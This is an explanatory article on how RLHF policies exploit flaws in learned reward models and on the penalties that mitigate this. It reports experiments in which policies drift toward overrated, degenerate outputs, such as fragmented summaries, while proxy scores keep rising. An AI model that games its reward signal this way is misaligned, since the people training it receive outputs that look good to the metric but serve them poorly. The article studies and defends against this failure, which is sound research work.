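A search over powers of ten can miss the best weight, so values a factor of three to either side of the best one found are also worth trying. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates for four weights of a penalty on the policy: 48.7% at 0.0003, 58.4% at 0.001, 55.5% at 0.003 and 47.6% at 0.01. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference of about 3 points between the middle two may be noise.

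Policy training is even noisier. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points across three repeats of one baseline. With that much noise, the averages of two sets of three runs have to differ by about 9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The seventh step has a trap. Policy training for language models usually maximises

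$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the second term penalises distance from the starting model. Liu and colleagues describe this as a regularised risk maximisation problem, and β plays the part that λ has in reward training. Since halving all the scores has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, a size penalty may improve a policy simply by keeping it closer to its start. To rule this out, engineers can retune β for every candidate or compare policies at equal distances from the starting model. With three candidates, the unpenalised model, three values of β and three seeds, that makes 36 policy runs, so the earlier steps have to narrow the field first.

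### Matching the penalty to the defect

| Defect | Measure | Penalty | Sign of too little | Sign of too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary level | Average score per model or prompt | Squared sum of each pair | One model in an ensemble always has the lowest score | On ranked lists, the gaps shrink too; on robots, finishing early no longer pays |
| Runaway scale | Predicted against actual agreement among labellers | Squared gap, or label smoothing | The model predicts 99% where 80% of labellers agree | Predictions crowd around 50%, even for clear cases |
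| Jagged reward over time | Squared second differences along a trajectory | Second-difference penalty | The policy stops at a false resting point | A sudden failure lowers the reward only gradually |
| Setbacks that look like progress | Share of marked setbacks after which the score falls | Relations between moments, alongside time labels | The score rises while the robot undoes its work | All scores collapse towards zero |
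| Uninformative partial scores | Accuracy halfway through a response | Look-ahead and smoothness terms | Halfway accuracy near 50% | The score takes many tokens to fall after a decisive error |
| Sensitivity to harmless changes | Accuracy on reworded pairs, or score change under sensor noise | Paraphrase penalty, or gradient penalty | Rewording reverses rankings | Accuracy on the original pairs falls, or the reward becomes flat |
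| Scores that contradict comparisons | Share of reversed pairs | Reversal penalty | The model ranks pairs against clear preferences | Comparisons overrule scores that were right |
| High scores for unfamiliar behaviour | Independent judgement of the policy's own output | Text-generation loss, or a prior reward | The learned reward rises while quality falls | The policy hardly improves, or repeats the prior's mistakes |

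Engineers can measure most of these defects from data they already have, but the last appears only after a policy has started to train.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot settle the choice

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training comparisons, such as pairs of responses from the starting model. A policy in training produces different responses and moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates.

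Suppose the starting model gives one particular bad response to a prompt once in a thousand samples. The reward model scores it 10 points above all the others, which are equally good and have equal scores. About 0.2% of random pairs contain the bad response, so the error barely affects held-out accuracy. But the best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With β = 1, the bad response rises from 0.1% of outputs to 96%. If the reward model had scored it only 3 points above the others, its share would be 2%.

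In Ono and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% as ordinary training moved the policy away from its starting point. More varied test sets help somewhat. Hong and colleagues' test splits with unfamiliar prompts and responses from unfamiliar models are harder than an ordinary held-out set, but none of those responses came from a model trained against the reward being tested.

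Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps. Randomly capping the gaps barely changed accuracy but badly hurt the policy. In the Event2Reward experiments, a model that ranked held-out pairs well produced no extra improvement in the policy.

Another way to address the problem is to keep updating the reward model while the policy trains. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's hidden states into the reward model and retrain a small part of it at every step. They report that this raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0%. The method needs no new labels, because it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as the preferred and rejected ones. But if the reward model ranks a bad response first, the update trains it to do so again.

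### The gold-reward experiment

The standard way to study this failure goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As in the tests of GRM, a strong "gold" model stands in for people, so researchers can measure "true" quality as often as they like. Ono and colleagues describe the design in four stages:

1. Fine-tune a language model on reference responses.
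2. Sample two responses per prompt and let the gold model choose between them.
3. Train a proxy reward model on those choices.
4. Train the policy against the proxy, and score its responses with the gold model.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarise the 2022 result. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, so the proxy's score alone cannot be used to tell when the gold score has peaked.

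Ono and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. Before reinforcement learning, the gold model scored Pythia's summaries above human-written ones in 15.7% of cases. Ordinary training raised this to a peak of 55.8%, but it had fallen to 21.0% after 2,000 steps. One of the final summaries was a string of fragments separated by slashes, which the gold model scored at −8.56, compared with −0.44 for the human summary.

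One weakness of this design is that a gold model is more consistent than a group of people, so its labels are cleaner than real ones. Another is that its labels reflect its own preferences, and results vary with the judge. In Ono and colleagues' test, the best policy had a win rate of 60.0% with the gold model, 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.7% with Gemma 3 27B. The policy did better than ordinary training with all three judges, so the comparison between methods was more reliable than the absolute win rates.

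Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold win rate on the same prompts they used for the final evaluation. This inflates every method's results, especially for methods with many settings to choose from. In a real project, engineers can avoid this by using one set of human judgements to choose λ and a fresh set to report the result. A gold-model simulation beforehand can still help them find the right range of λ without collecting human judgements.

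### Can a metric replace policy training?

A metric that predicted policy quality would make most of those 36 runs unnecessary. Accuracy is a poor candidate, as the title of a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, suggests. Accuracy on the policy's own responses might do better. Ono and colleagues measured both this accuracy and the win rate for SignCert-PO, a training method with an adjustable level of caution.

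| Training | Pythia 1B: accuracy | Pythia 1B: win rate | Qwen2.5 1.5B: accuracy | Qwen2.5 1.5B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.9% | 21.0% | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| SignCert-PO, caution 0.1 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 67.1% | 66.0% |
| SignCert-PO, caution 0.4 | 62.8% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 60.1% |
| SignCert-PO, caution 0.5 | 64.6% | 53.4% | 71.7% | 53.6% |

For Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy rises down the table while the win rate falls. This is probably because a very cautious policy stays close to its starting point, where the reward model is accurate, and so gains little. Accuracy on the policy's responses is still a useful warning sign, since a value near 50% means the reward no longer guides training.

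Some metrics for robots and games compare trajectories or whole policies. One is PPAC, which Wang, Ou and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. PPAC uses pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories to build a series of policies, each in theory better than the one before. It copies the policy that produced the rejected trajectories, estimates from the preferred ones how valuable each action is, and improves the copy step by step. It then runs these policies, adds up the candidate reward for each, and calculates the rank correlation between those totals and the order of the policies.

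The researchers tested the metric on five rewards whose order of quality they had fixed themselves. TAC, an earlier metric, checks only whether the reward ranks the preferred behaviour above the rejected one. DoorKey is a grid world in which an agent must fetch a key and open a door, and HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot.

| Candidate reward | DoorKey: TAC | DoorKey: PPAC | HalfCheetah: TAC | HalfCheetah: PPAC |
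|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC ranked all five rewards in the intended order, whereas TAC separated only the useless reward from the rest. PPAC also correctly gave the true reward and its shaped version the same score. STARC, a metric that requires the true reward, did not do so in either task. When Wang and colleagues replaced the ladder with D-REX's method of adding noise to a copied policy, the true reward scored only 0.83 in DoorKey, below its shaped version.

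These results don't show that PPAC predicts policy quality, because the main experiments never train policies on the five rewards. A small bonus for a second goal may leave the best policy unchanged, in which case the reward should score close to the true one. The ladder also covers only behaviour between the rejected and preferred trajectories, so it is unlikely to include the behaviour of a policy that exploits a loophole. Wang and colleagues say that a high score certifies a reward only for behaviour the trajectories cover.

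PPAC is therefore most useful for rejecting bad candidates before the compute-heavy runs. By design, it is unaffected by any rescaling of the reward, so it can't help much in choosing the weight of a size penalty. It also requires running every policy on the ladder, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

### The case for regularising the policy instead

Since the damage happens during policy training, one could regularise the policy instead of the reward model. This works even with another organisation's reward model, for which the training data may be unavailable, and it acts on the responses that the policy produces.

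The KL penalty is the usual tool. In the overrated-response example, raising β from 1 to 3.3 cuts the response's share from 96% to 2%. But the penalty also holds back real improvements. Suppose that on another prompt, a response with a 10% share is truly better by 2 points. The best policy raises its share to 45% with β = 1 but only to 17% with β = 3.3. Wang, Liu and Blanchet object that the KL penalty limits how far the policy can follow a wrong reward but does not correct the reward.

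Shrinking all the scores by the same factor has the same drawback, so a size penalty that does only this adds nothing to what β already does. Reward-side penalties are worth using only if they lower the wrong scores more than the right ones.

Three methods from 2026 try to be more selective than the KL penalty on the policy side.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that policies exploit sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the response raises the score a lot. They therefore use gradient regularisation, which subtracts γ times the squared length of the policy's gradient from the objective and so steers training towards flatter regions. In practice, they compute the gradient twice, the second time after a small shift in the policy's parameters. This increases the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes over 7 seconds.

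The argument for flat regions assumes that similar responses have similar true quality. Suppose the true gap between two similar responses is at most 0.5, but the reward model gives a gap of more than 2. By Ackermann and colleagues' bound, every such pair has an expected Bradley–Terry loss at least 0.13 above the minimum. A policy that rarely produces such pairs stays where the reward is more accurate. However, the proof covers policies with continuous actions, not text, where a single wrong digit can make two similar responses differ greatly in quality. A reward model can also be wrong across a flat region. If it overrates all long answers by about the same amount, there may be no sharp peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favour flat but incorrect maxima, though they saw no such case.

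The experiments used Qwen2.5 models trained on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano compared their responses with reference answers. For the 1.5B model, the whole pipeline was repeated three times, each time with a new starting policy and reward model. "Resets" means regularly making the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.

| Policy | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularisation |
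|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B, first pipeline | 25.1% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 1.5B, second pipeline | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 1.5B, third pipeline | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.2% |
| 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation beat the plain KL penalty in all three pipelines, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Ackermann and colleagues report that it does significantly better than both the plain KL penalty and resets when the reward model is weak. The comparison with resets supports this, since resets won only in the third pipeline, which had the most accurate reward model. The lead over the plain KL penalty shows no such pattern.

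The effect was larger when a language model served as the reward. A 1.5B policy trained on school maths, with a model of the same size judging correctness, ended with 1.9% of its answers correct without regularisation, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. When the reward was an exact check of the answer, a 0.5B policy did worse with the KL penalty (44.2%) than with no penalty (52.1%), and best with gradient regularisation (56.2%). Neither penalty weight was tuned for the maths tasks.

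**Advantage-sign robustness.** Many algorithms sample several responses to a prompt and compute each one's advantage, its score minus the group's average. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error in the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. SignCert-PO asks how far the last layer of the reward model would have to change to flip the sign. If $A_j$ is the advantage and $d_j$ the distance between the response's hidden state and the group average, the answer is $|A_j|/d_j$. The method then multiplies the advantage by

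$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon\, d_j}{|A_j|}.$$

With ε = 0.1 and a distance of 2, an advantage of 0.6 shrinks to 0.4, while an advantage of 0.1 becomes −0.1. So the method reverses its least certain updates and weakens the others. The caution setting in the earlier table is the share of responses whose advantage the method reverses.

The next table shows gold win rates after training. "Ordinary" training includes a KL penalty. UWO subtracts the disagreement within a group of reward models from their average score. BSPO changes reward-model training to discourage responses unlike those in the data. TL;DR is the summarisation task.

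| Task and policy | Start | Ordinary | UWO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
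| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO comes first in five of the six rows. Its largest gain, 39 points for Pythia 1B, depends on when training stops. At the best point of each run, SignCert-PO averaged 62.1% and ordinary training 55.8%, a difference of about 6 points. SignCert-PO has the advantage of not requiring a search for that point, but the table makes this advantage look larger than it is. The method also needs a KL penalty. With β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

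The baseline may also have been weak. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same Pythia model on the same task with the same gold model, and reached 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty after trying six values of β from 0.03 to 0.08. Ono and colleagues tried 0.01 and 0.1 but nothing in between. β may explain only part of the gap, because the set-ups differ in other ways. For example, Ackermann and colleagues' reward model was trained on more than twice as many comparisons.

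**Distributionally robust regret.** Robust optimisation usually chooses the policy that does best under the worst reward function within distance δ of the learned one. Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that this is too pessimistic, and minimise the worst-case regret instead. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward function.

If three responses have learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the errors in these scores add up to at most 2, always choosing the first response has a worst-case regret of 1. Choosing the first 75% of the time and the second 25% achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret, 0.75. Maximising the worst-case value would instead split the probability evenly between these two responses, although the first has the higher score. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned ranking is correct, minimising worst-case regret is never worse than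 maximising worst-case value.

During training, the method adds a bonus for responses that score highly but that the policy rarely gives, and δ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The bonus spreads the policy over several good candidates, but it could also promote a rare response that the reward model overrates. SignCert-PO would discount such a response if it had an unusual hidden state.

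With a Qwen2.5 0.5B policy and five seeds, the gold reward under the regret method peaked at 1.43 above its starting value, compared with 1.27 for plain GRPO, the algorithm it builds on, and 0.79 for worst-case value. A simpler version of the regret method, with a fixed δ and the whole bonus on one response, reached only 1.17. No run used an ordinary KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method improves on the most common remedy.

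### The missing comparisons

No study compares these three methods with each other, and the evidence on how they compare with reward-side methods is uneven. Ackermann and colleagues tested no reward-side methods, but their comparison with the KL penalty is the fairest of the three. They chose the learning rate separately for each method, and for the two smaller policies their published grids list five weights for the KL penalty and three for gradient regularisation.

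Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with two reward-side methods, UWO and BSPO. They tried six caution settings for their own method and three for BSPO, while the paper lists none for UWO. Most of the UWO and BSPO results for the larger policies come from one seed. BSPO still beat SignCert-PO by 12 points on Qwen2.5 1.5B. They also tried retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses during training. On Pythia 1B, retraining raised the result for ordinary training from 21.0% to 57.6%, almost as high as SignCert-PO, and combining it with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%. The retraining results come from one seed, but they suggest that the benefits of the two approaches overlap a good deal.

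In Wang, Liu and Blanchet's benchmark, the reward-side methods all did worse than plain GRPO. InfoRM, which trains the reward model to discard information irrelevant to the preferences, peaked at 0.87. BSPO peaked at 0.96, and two kinds of ensemble peaked at 0.94 and 1.00. The paper's main text describes a grid search for the regret method's variants but no comparable search for these baselines.

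None of the three studies included the simpler penalties: squared gaps, centring, paraphrase consistency, temporal coherence or GRM's text loss. GRM's test with PPO had no KL penalty, so it shows that the regularised reward model resists over-optimisation better than its baselines, but not that it does better than a KL penalty with a well-chosen β.

A fair test would vary λ and β together, use the same number of settings and seeds for each method, and report both peak and final quality. If a reward-side penalty still helped at the best β, it would be correcting the reward and not just slowing changes in the policy. Testing five values of each with three seeds would take 75 policy runs, which is feasible for models of the size used in these studies.
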